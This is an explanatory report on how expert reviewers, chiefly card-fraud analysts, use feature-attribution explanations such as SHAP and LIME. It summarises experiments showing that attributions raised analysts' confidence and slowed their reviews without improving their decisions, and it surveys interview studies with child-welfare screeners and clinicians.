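# What expert reviewers need from AI explanations and what feature attribution gives them

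## How experts review flagged cases, and what a feature attribution shows them

Many organisations use machine-learning models to score cases, for example to predict whether a payment is fraudulent, a borrower will repay, or a product review is fake. Often the model is unsure or a mistake would be serious, so an experienced person reviews the case and decides. Most of these models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, so software makers put an explanation beside the score, usually a feature attribution. A feature is one input to the model, such as the age of a card or the number of past orders. A feature attribution gives each feature a number showing how far it moved the model's output on one case, and the reviewer sees the few features with the largest numbers.

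Card fraud is a convenient setting for studying how experts use feature attributions to review flagged cases. Analysts make quick, frequent decisions, cardholder disputes often reveal later whether a charge was fraudulent, and researchers have tested attributions with professional fraud analysts.

### One purchase, from score to decision

Suppose a customer orders a $900 camera from an online shop late one evening. The shop first saw the customer's card two days ago, and the delivery address differs from the billing address. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied a real system that handles orders like this one at a large online merchant, which they do not name.

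A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score under 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and automatically declines those that score 617 or more, which make up another 3.2%. The remaining orders, roughly one in seven, fall in the review band between those scores, where a person decides. The merchant's own rules also send some orders from outside the band to review. The camera order scores 560, so an analyst reviews it.

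Orders in the band are the ones the model classifies with the least confidence. Only about 15% of those in the study's data were fraudulent, so an analyst who declined them all would reject between five and six genuine orders for each fraudulent one.

Other companies use different rules to decide which cases people review. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a system for banks and card networks in which a transaction above a risk threshold raises an alert for an analyst, and a random sample of transactions goes to review regardless of score. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 people who work on payments and fraud at online merchants, found that merchants screen an average of 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and decline 18% of the orders they screen this way.

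The analyst who opens the camera order has to scroll through a page that lists the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the apparent location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst tries to form a picture of the buyer and the purchase from this information before choosing one of three buttons.

Approving a genuine order earns the merchant the sale. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the real cardholder disputes the charge, and the merchant loses the camera and the money and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Declining a genuine order risks losing the sale and perhaps the customer. The analyst can also escalate the case to a senior analyst, who checks it more slowly and thoroughly and may contact the customer or look into the customer's online presence. Escalation usually produces the right answer,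 but after talking to the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalated order as taking ten minutes.

Ten minutes is a long time in this job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same system without the escalation button, reported average decision times of 43 to 60 seconds, depending on what the screen showed. Analysts are accountable for both speed and correctness, and the balance between the two shifts with the client and the season, such as on Black Friday. One analyst found the later experiment much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer transactions to review in the time available. Merchants are unlikely to ease this pressure by hiring more staff. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 29% named lower operating costs as their first priority in fraud management, up from 10% in 2024, and 52% expected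 to spend the same or less on fraud staff over the next two years.

Some developers now want language models to do part of the review. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, placed an agent built on a large language model between the fraud classifier and the human reviewer. The agent handled only cases with middling scores. It could look up the transaction details, a feature attribution, the links between accounts and similar labelled cases, and it returned a verdict with written reasons. On a balanced sample of simulated payments, it got 65.0% right, compared with 71.7% for a simple cut-off on the classifier's score. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent rationale for each error. This was a single agent tested on simulated data, so the result is weak evidence of what a better one could do. Still, a reviewer who receives cases from such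 a system has to check the agent's explanation as well as any others.

### The list of six features

Besides the score of 560, the analyst may see a box like this one for the camera order:

| Line on the screen | Colour | Effect on the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Card first seen in this shop 2 days ago | red | raised it |
| Delivery address differs from billing address | red | raised it |
| Email address known to this shop for 3 years | green | lowered it |
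| Order value of $900 | red | raised it |
| Buyer's connection is 640 km from billing address | red | raised it |
| No disputed orders on this account | green | lowered it |

The lines are invented, but the format is the one Jesus and colleagues used. The model in their study had 111 features. The explanation program computes a number for each, and the software keeps the six features with the largest numbers, ignoring sign, and sorts them by size. It then replaces each feature's internal name with a plain description and converts its value into a familiar unit, such as days instead of seconds. The box leaves out the other 105 features, but the analyst can still look up the transaction data elsewhere on the page.

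Each line is a statement about the model. "Card first seen in this shop 2 days ago", in red, means that this input raised the score relative to a baseline, the reference case or set of cases against which the program measures a feature's effect. It does not mean that a new card proves fraud, or even that the card is new. If the shop's records are wrong, the program will explain the score that those records produced.

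Later screens show more information. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) modelled its screen on professional risk tools ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The screen showed the score, the percentage of cases that score lower, and a bar chart of four features. Short "reason codes" appeared below these. The software generates these sentences from the attribution, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Reviewers could use a separate panel to look up the raw values and see how common they were. The attribution itself was still a ranked list of inputs with a direction for each.

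### Three programs that make such lists

The 2021 and 2022 fraud studies compared three widely used programs. All three produce post-hoc explanations, meaning they explain a finished model that wasn't designed to provide explanations. The programs differ in how they divide credit for the model's output among its input features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the case's features one at a time, recording how the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can change the result, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. This average is the feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The fraud studies use TreeSHAP, a fast version for models made of decision trees.

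*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case (5,000 in the 2021 fraud study), runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's output for cases close to the original. The weights in that sum make up the list of feature attributions.

TreeInterpreter works only on tree models. It follows the case down each tree and, at every fork, credits the feature used there with the change in the model's expected output. According to the *treeinterpreter* documentation, these credits and a starting value add up exactly to the prediction. The method is quick, but it considers only one ordering of the features, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates the resulting bias with a model whose output changes only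 when several conditions all hold. The conditions matter equally, but those near the top of the tree get much less credit than those near the bottom.

Jesus and colleagues compared the features that SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME listed for the same fraud cases. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53.0% of their features in common, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, which is between one and two features in a list of six. LIME's lists were also repetitive, using only 34 of the 111 features, one of which appeared in 89.7% of the transactions. Two analysts reviewing the same camera order with the same score could therefore see largely different reasons for that score because their employers had installed different software.

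### Who uses explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Among those whose organisations already used explanations, feature attribution was by far the most popular technique. The most common users were machine-learning engineers rather than reviewers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators.

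Different people need different things from an explanation of a model's output. An engineer uses attributions to check whether the model has learned a spurious pattern, and can retrain it if so. An auditor or regulator needs evidence about whether the model as a whole is sound. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, and European data protection law requires organisations to give people in that position meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. An expert reviewer must decide a single case within a minute or so, and usually can't change the model. The rest of this report is about expert reviewers.

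These groups are easy to confuse because papers define "end user" differently. Bhatt and colleagues use it for either the person who acts on a model's output or the person whom the decision affects, whereas Jesus and colleagues use it only for the decision-maker, such as a judge, a doctor or a fraud analyst. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) found that most explanation methods had generic goals and no clear use or intended user. To address this, they sorted the uses of explanations by who reads them and what that person has to accomplish with them.

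### What attributions should do for a reviewer

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the case for showing attributions to experts with a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has the flu. The program lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. (Green marks support here, the reverse of the fraud screen's colours.) The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether these grounds are sensible, and accept or reject the prediction accordingly. Lundberg and Lee likewise expected that interpreting a model's output correctly would produce "appropriate user trust", meaning trust where it is warranted.

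Jesus and colleagues expected an explanation to speed up fraud review by pointing the analyst to the information that most influenced the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues added that it might help analysts confirm a good score or override a bad one, and that more confident analysts would escalate fewer orders. In the camera example, an analyst who knew that the customer had just replaced an expired card could recognize the top line of the box as a poor reason and discount the score.

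But much of the early support for the idea came from engineering tasks, such as choosing and improving models. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that non-experts using LIME could pick the better of two text classifiers and improve a bad one. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, but LIME helped reveal that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either. That fault was easy to recognise and ran through the whole dataset. A fraud analyst instead sees a plausible list of features for a single borderline order, and the list may not help. In the 2022 experiment, the attributions slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions.

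Afterwards, Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the three participating analysts how they would improve the explanations. The analysts wanted to know whether a stated reason fitted how they and their team usually decide, and they thought that seeing how accurate an explanation had been on earlier transactions would help them trust it. For the camera order, they would need to know what the team did with similar orders and how those turned out. They also wanted an easy way to check the reason against the rest of the data, such as confirming on the spot that the card is two days old. One asked for all the important points in a single window, because scrolling through the whole transaction to find them takes time that analysts don't have.

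## The fraud-review experiment and what its analysts asked for

The 2022 experiment was a revised version of one run a year earlier. In the first, Jesus and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter on the merchant's orders with three professional analysts. That test differed from the analysts' real job in ways that could change the results, so four of the researchers joined a group from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford to run it again. The new team, Amarasinghe and colleagues, used the same system and the same three analysts. They posted their results in June 2022 and published them in March 2024 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

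Explanations did not make the analysts reliably more accurate than the model's score alone in either experiment. The results conflict on several other points, partly because the two groups chose the orders and counted the mistakes differently.

### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 orders from the review band in November 2019 so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first reviewed 200 orders with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with the score and a list of six features, 300 for each explanation program. They could approve or decline an order but couldn't escalate it.

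| Screen in the 2021 experiment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

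Adding the score shortened the average review by a quarter but lowered the analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51%, barely better than a coin toss on this sample. With explanations, they regained between 5.5 and 8.7 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. Even the 11-point drop had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time if the score had no effect on accuracy. It counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the customary 0.05.

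The 50/50 mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders is a bigger problem. These analysts were used to a queue in which about 15% of orders are fraudulent, and they approved most of what they saw. That habit is sensible at 15%, but it lets through a lot of fraud when half the orders are fraudulent.

The share of fraud in the sample also affects which screen looks best. With only the data, the analysts caught more frauds than they did with explanations, but they also turned away more genuine customers. Catching fraud counts heavily toward accuracy in a sample that is half fraud. If the share of fraud fell to 15% and the error rates in the table stayed the same, accuracy would be about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with the explanations. The analysts would then be slightly more accurate with explanations than with data only, rather than less accurate. Real analysts might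 behave differently when fraud is rarer, so this recalculation can't replace an experiment on a realistic queue.

### A second experiment, closer to the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues drew the experiment's orders from 231,362 placed between late September and late November 2019. They kept the real fraud rate of about 15%, left out any order the analysts had seen before, and restored the escalate button. The experiment had seven arms, each with a different version of the screen, and the analysts reviewed 500 orders in each arm.

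Five of the arms repeated the earlier ones: data only, data with the score, and data and score with each of the three explanation programs. The score-only arm is needed to test the explanations, because if analysts did better with a score and an explanation than with neither, the score alone might account for the improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 trial for not ruling this out. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and explanations together than with their own knowledge alone, but the trial never tested the predictions without the explanations.

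The other two arms showed placebo explanations, which looked like the real lists but had useless contents. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. These arms would show whether the mere presence of a list changed how analysts worked.

After each order, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the decision and whether they had enough information to make it. They answered the same questions in every arm, which allowed comparisons that were impossible in the first experiment, where the questions were only about the explanations.

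### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured percent dollar regret, which is the revenue a merchant loses through wrong decisions as a percentage of what it would earn if every decision were right. They chose this over accuracy because accuracy counts a declined $20 order from a genuine customer and an approved $2,000 fraud as equal mistakes, although the fraud costs the merchant far more.

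They set the weights by analysing the merchant's data and consulting the analysts:

- Approving a genuine order is worth four times its price. The sale accounts for one of these, and the customer's expected future business for the other three.
- Declining a genuine order costs 0.8 times its price. Half of such sales are lost for good, since some customers simply pay another way, and this costs 0.5. One customer in ten never comes back, and a tenth of the future business is worth 0.3.
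- Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price. This covers the immediate losses plus the longer-term risks of attracting more fraud and incurring penalties.
- Declining a fraudulent order neither earns nor costs anything.

The regret over a set of orders is then:

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

In the paper's symbols, a good sale has the weight 1 + λ and a wrongly declined one costs β + δλ, with λ = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. A missed fraud has the weight α = −3 because it reduces revenue. The regret formula above uses the size of that loss, so the 3 is positive there.

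If a merchant receives ten orders of $100 each, eight genuine and two fraudulent, the possible revenue is 8 × $400 = $3,200. Two analysts who each judge eight of the orders correctly are both 80% accurate, but their regret can differ. An analyst whose two errors are declining genuine orders costs the merchant 2 × $80 = $160, a regret of 5%. An analyst whose two errors are approving the frauds costs it 2 × $300 = $600, a regret of 18.75%.

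With these weights, declining an order has a lower expected cost than approving it once the chance of fraud passes about 21%. At that point, the expected cost of declining (0.8 × 79% of the price) equals the expected cost of approving (3 × 21% of the price). An analyst who declines only when fraud is more likely than not will approve too many fraudulent orders, even though that rule gives the best accuracy.

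Somebody has to choose the weights, and another merchant might choose differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues varied them and report that their findings held.

The experiment had no senior analysts to review escalated orders, so each escalation counts as a correct decision that took an assumed ten minutes (600 seconds). Escalations therefore add no regret but greatly increase the average decision time.

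### What the score and the explanations changed

The last column of this table excludes the 600 seconds added for escalations, so it shows roughly the average time the analysts themselves spent on an order.

| Screen in the 2022 experiment | Regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Average time | Time without the escalation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
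| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

None of the accuracy figures reaches 85%, which the merchant would get by approving every order in the band without review. Approving everything would still be a bad policy. If fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, it would mean a regret of about 13%, and the analysts had lower regret than that on every screen. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, which shows how far the two measures can diverge.

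Showing analysts the score cut their average time by 28 seconds, reduced escalations by more than half, and raised accuracy by almost six points. Regret barely changed, because the analysts declined fewer genuine orders (12.0%, down from 18.7%) but still caught only about half of the frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistake.

In the first experiment, the score had lowered accuracy. The change in the mix of orders can't explain this reversal, because the score still lowers accuracy in the 2021 figures when they are adjusted to 15% fraud. The first experiment had only 200 orders on each of the two screens, so the reversal may be largely due to chance.

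The explanations brought no such benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues compared each program, and then all three together, with the score-only screen. They found no significant difference in regret, accuracy, the other error rates, or how often the analysts escalated. They had expected escalations to fall, but escalations were slightly more common with all three programs.

Reviews did take longer, by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). A regression that controlled for differences between the three analysts and for the value of each order gave almost the same figures. With LIME, reviews took 6 seconds longer on average, which could easily be chance.

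Some of this delay comes from the assumed 600 seconds per escalation, which nobody timed. With 500 orders per screen, each additional escalation raises the average by 1.2 seconds. The analysts escalated 11 orders with the score alone and 16 with TreeSHAP, so the five additional escalations account for 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds. For TreeInterpreter, three additional escalations account for 3.6 of its 14.3 extra seconds. The other 10 seconds or so in each case are the analysts' own time.

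The score saved 28 seconds, of which 22 came from fewer escalations. The analysts' own part of the review became less than 6 seconds shorter. The saving would be much smaller for a merchant whose senior analysts need five minutes per escalated order instead of ten.

### The placebo lists and the analysts' confidence

Reviews with the random list averaged only 5 seconds longer than those with the score alone, largely because the analysts escalated very few orders in that arm. Without the time added for escalations, reviews took 11 seconds longer with random features than with the score alone, and 14.5 seconds longer with irrelevant details. Both delays are at least as long as those for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. These are simple differences between averages, but they suggest that analysts spend ten seconds or more on a list of six items even when nothing in it is useful. LIME added only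 4 seconds, and the analysts may have learned to skim its repetitive lists.

The decisions were also about as good with the placebo lists as with the real ones. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant details, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the three explanation programs.

The analysts responded differently to the placebos and the real explanations, though. They gave the highest confidence rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of their decisions when they saw only the data and 24% when they also saw the score. Real explanations raised this by more than ten further points, while placebo lists left confidence about the same as with the score alone. The analysts also rated the information on the placebo screen lower than that on the data-only screen. The placebo screen still showed the full transaction data and the score, so the bad list apparently made the whole page seem worse.

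So the analysts could tell a sensible list from a useless one, and they felt surer of their decisions with the sensible one, but their decisions were no better. They doubted the placebo lists but didn't ask for help more often, escalating fewer orders in those two arms than in any other. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later also saw confidence rise while accuracy stayed the same with several versions of the Shapley value.

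Explanations may sway language models more easily than they sway people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human judges and found that including an explanatory text raised the models' confidence ratings, regardless of its content.

This is a reason for organisations to distrust satisfaction surveys when choosing an explanation tool. If the merchant had only asked its analysts whether the explanations helped, they would have said yes, and the merchant would have paid for explanations that slowed reviews.

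### Three analysts and a fixed order of screens

The experiment included only three analysts. They were the merchant's whole available review team, but another team might use the lists differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned orders to the screens at random, which prevents one screen from getting all the easy cases. Their regression accounts for steady differences between the analysts, such as one always being slower. Neither step makes up for having so few analysts.

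The results on missed frauds are also imprecise, because each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with explanations, which would be a serious loss if it were real. But with so few frauds, two arms would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate harm or a moderate benefit. The finding that explanations slowed the analysts down is firmer because it rests on all 500 orders per arm.

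The order of the screens also makes it hard to compare the real explanations with the placebos. All three analysts started with data only, then got the score, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebo lists last. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% in the first arm to 81% in the second and about 86% in the last two, so their habits were probably shifting over the course of the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists, which would make the placebos look better than they are.

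However, practice probably doesn't explain the main result. The score-only arm came before all the explanation arms, so practice should have made the reviews with explanations faster, but they were slower. TreeSHAP may have done worse because it was the first list the analysts had to get used to. A longer trial could test this by letting them work with each screen for some weeks before timing their reviews.

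The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that this was an important difference from live work, where they find out how they are doing and adjust. Feedback may matter even more when analysts are given explanations, because they can only learn which reasons to trust by seeing how the orders turned out.

Finally, the experiment concerns orders that were hard for the model to classify. An explanation may be more useful when a model is confidently wrong for a reason an expert can recognise, as with the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". The merchant's system automatically declines the highest-scoring orders, so no analyst would normally see such a mistake.

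### What the analysts asked for

After the analysts finished reviewing, Amarasinghe and colleagues talked informally with each of them about the explanations, the balance between speed and correctness, and how closely the experiment resembled their daily work. The paper summarizes the analysts' requests as more context around the listed features and a screen layout that makes the important information faster to find. It attributes both requests to the analysts as a group and doesn't report how many of the three made each one.

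As part of the context, they wanted a comparison with their own decisions and their team's. Suppose the second line for the camera order, the mismatch between the delivery and billing addresses, has a large red number. The analyst may remember that the team approves most such orders in December because people are sending presents. But the analyst can't tell from the attribution whether colleagues would give the mismatch as much weight as the model did.

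Team practice may be less uniform than this request implies. In the 2021 experiment, a small set of orders went to all three analysts. On average, two analysts made the same decision 77% of the time when they saw only the data, and 63% of the time when they also saw the score. A display of what "the team" usually does would have to include the disagreements, or it would give analysts a false impression of consensus.

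The analysts also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders. A developer would probably take "accurate" to mean that the listed features were the ones that moved the score. An analyst deciding on an order is more likely to care whether the reason pointed to actual fraud. For example, the analyst might want to know how many of the last hundred orders with a new card at the top of the list the real cardholder disputed. An attribution for a single order can't show this, however faithfully it describes the model.

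This request fits the finding that the analysts felt more confident with explanations. They had no record of when the explanations had been right, so they had little basis for deciding how confident to be.

To check a reason against the rest of the data, an analyst currently has to search the page, for example to see whether an older card on the camera buyer's account has just expired. The search may take only a few seconds, but the analysts' own part of a review lasted less than a minute on average.

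Only one analyst asked for a single window with the important points, but the timings support the idea. Reviews took longer with the lists, which gave the analysts more to read and removed nothing from the page. If the box had also brought together the card history, the addresses and past disputes, it might have saved more time in scrolling than it added in reading.

These requests are limited evidence of what expert reviewers in general need. They come from three people at one merchant, whose jobs are very different from those of the clinicians and child-welfare workers other researchers have interviewed. The three had also just worked through hundreds of feature lists when they were asked how to improve them, and people asked that question will tend to suggest a better list. The analysts might have wanted something else if they had been asked what they would like on an empty screen.

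The experiment also gives reason to doubt that analysts can judge what helps them, since they rated the information more highly when it came with explanations, even though the explanations did not improve their decisions. Their requests are more credible than those ratings because the analysts were describing particular obstacles in work they know well. But they were still guessing at what would help, and a record of past decisions or an easier way to check facts might only give them more to read.

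Amarasinghe and colleagues did not build or test any of the features the analysts asked for, but others have begun to build related tools. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a prototype that compares a payment with similar past ones. It explains why the model scored them differently, but not how a team decided the past ones. Dou and Cao have tried it only on simulated payments, without any fraud analysts.

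## Finding out what experts need before choosing an explanation

The fraud analysts said what they wanted only after the experiment. Researchers have also asked child-welfare workers, hospital staff and people in several other professions what they wanted, often before choosing an explanation. Many of those experts did want feature attributions.

A good way to find out what experts need is to watch them work first, go through real cases with them, ask what they would check next, show them some mock-ups, and then compare what they said with what they do. This works better than interviews alone because experts do much of their work out of habit and leave those parts out when they describe the job, and few people can predict how they will use a screen they have never seen.

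### Watching the work

The best-documented example comes from child welfare. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a US county, staff called screeners decide whether to send an investigator. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was about to introduce a risk model. The model scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years.

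The researchers began by watching screeners decide cases without the model for two days. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over the details, and reached its decision after a minute or two of discussion. Screeners spent much of the time identifying "risk factors", such as a very young child, and "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life, and weighing them against each other. From this, the researchers learned how long a team could spend on an explanation and how it reasoned about a case. Screeners might not have mentioned either in an interview, because both were routine to them.

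Watching experts work also shows what information they have that the model lacks. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a similar tool had been running for about five years. They followed workers through phone calls, database searches and reports, asking questions along the way.

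They found that how far workers relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about a case beyond the model's data and partly on pressure from the organisation. A supervisor who wants to close a case without investigation must go through an override process if the score is 18 or higher. Explaining the score doesn't remove that pressure, and a developer who had studied only the screen wouldn't have known about it.

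### Going through real cases

The Colorado researchers next split the 19 screeners into three teams and gave each team seven to nine past cases to decide in the usual way, but with the score added. This showed what screeners do when the score disagrees with their own judgment.

Sometimes the teams ignored the score. In one case, a team reviewed the family's history again because the score was surprisingly high. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. A one-sentence explanation of what the model predicts might have been enough to address that complaint, and would have been more direct than a list of features.

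Researchers can find out some of what experts need before a model exists by describing a hypothetical case to them. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software had classed as high-risk.

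The interviewers then asked how the clinicians would judge the alert and what they do now when an existing alert surprises them. The clinicians said they would need to know what was driving the prediction to decide whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene.

Asking an expert what they would do next is useful because the developer can then ask what information that action depends on. An analyst looking at the camera order might answer, "I'd see whether an older card on this account has just expired." If the developer asked what kind of explanation the analyst wanted, the analyst would more likely ask for a clearer list.

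### Showing mock-ups

People often change their minds when they see a design. In interviews, the Colorado screeners liked the idea of asking the model "what if" questions about a child's circumstances. When they saw a mock-up, they worried that colleagues would read the answers as advice on how to make a child safer, although the model does not identify causes. Some had also wanted to see similar past cases, but the mock-up raised fears of biased decisions, and Zytek and colleagues left the screen showing past cases out of the tool.

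The first mock-ups tend to reflect what researchers find interesting. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed design ideas to 12 of the Allegheny workers. The researchers brought three ideas to their first visit, mostly about statistical uncertainty and comparisons with past cases. After watching the work on that visit, they expanded the set to ten for the second. Workers responded well to designs that helped them understand the tool, control it or give it feedback, but the original themes of uncertainty and case comparison made them uneasy. If the researchers had stopped after the first visit, they would have missed most of what the workers liked.

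Asking experts to sketch a design before they see one can reduce this problem. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display for doctors treating badly injured children. They asked nine emergency physicians to spend five minutes sketching their own display before showing them any mock-ups.

### Experts who want attributions

Feature attributions did well in these studies. After the mock-ups, 13 of the Colorado screeners tried the finished tool on up to seven cases each, for a total of 73 case analyses. They marked the list of factor contributions, computed with SHAP, as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses. They marked a screen showing how the model had scored past cases as helpful in 20.5%, and the "what if" screen in 16.4%. They never marked the general ranking of the model's most important factors as helpful.

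The list probably did well because it matched how the screeners already worked. They weigh risk and protective factors in every case, so the researchers used the terms "risk" and "protective" and added a view with the two kinds side by side. The researchers also replaced the word "feature" with "factor", which screeners found more familiar. The first version listed all of the model's 400-odd factors, and the researchers cut it to ten after complaints.

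The 91.8% figure somewhat overstates the list's lead, because the list opened by default and the similar-cases screen was no longer available. The case data were synthetic, with no real outcomes, so Zytek and colleagues could not check whether the list led to better decisions.

The ten clinicians in Toronto wanted attributions for a different reason. They saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and they repeatedly said they needed to know which features had driven the model's output. Most of them already knew something about machine learning in medicine. The interviewers also asked them directly whether seeing the measurements that had most influenced the model would help, a question most people would answer yes to.

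Intensive-care staff in Bristol gave similar answers. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven doctors and nurses in two groups. One doctor said that a system that listed the factors supporting discharge would earn more trust than one that kept announcing that patients were ready. The interviews lasted only about 35 minutes and included no senior consultants.

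Larger groups were more divided. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, about a model that predicts from admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation:

- written reasons for and against the prediction, which 15 clinicians preferred overall
- words in the note highlighted by LIME, which 12 preferred
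- words highlighted according to the model's internal attention weights, which nobody ranked first
- notes from similar past patients, which ranked last for use in real clinical work, although more clinicians credited them with increasing trust than either kind of highlighting

Fourteen participants said the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking. A nurse who would notice "intubated" and "unresponsive" in a note is reassured when the software marks the same words.

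People who use attributions regularly also like them, but want more from them. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who had used LIME or SHAP at work. All 26 looked at the top five to eight features for each prediction of interest, and 21 liked seeing which features pushed the prediction up or down. However, 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation with the explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Only 11 said they understood how LIME works, and none understood how any other method works.

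These practitioners were policy researchers and doctors who also do research, and they used explanations to study models. Unlike a fraud analyst with a full queue, they can spend an afternoon on follow-up questions. But their complaint about accuracy resembles the fraud analysts' wish to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders.

Software experts had a similar mix of views. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten of them judged LIME and SHAP explanations for a model that looks for design shortcuts likely to make a program harder to change later. Half preferred LIME, saying it was clear and easy to use. For both methods, the experts said an explanation's value often depended on whether the highlighted features were relevant, and several wanted the irrelevant ones removed.

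Three fraud analysts at one merchant are too few to outweigh the nearly one hundred experts in these six studies, so their results don't show that experts in general have no use for attributions. Even the fraud analysts felt surer of their decisions with attributions than without. The six studies do support a narrower version of the fraud finding, that experts who like attributions still ask for things the list doesn't contain.

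### What changes from one job to another

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the work, most obviously in how much time people have. A fraud analyst has about a minute per order, and a child-welfare team has five to ten minutes per case. The Toronto clinicians thought examples of similar patients could help with a difficult diagnosis but had little appeal in intensive care or the emergency department, where nobody has time to read them. One of Hou and Wang's participants said that highlighted words save time, but that written reasons would give more depth if clinicians had longer.

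Some experts want to see the conclusion before the attribution. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial process experts consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommended setting. Raw SHAP values meant little to those who didn't know the method. The researchers removed those values, put a one-sentence recommendation at the top, and rounded "166.8 bar" to "165 bar".

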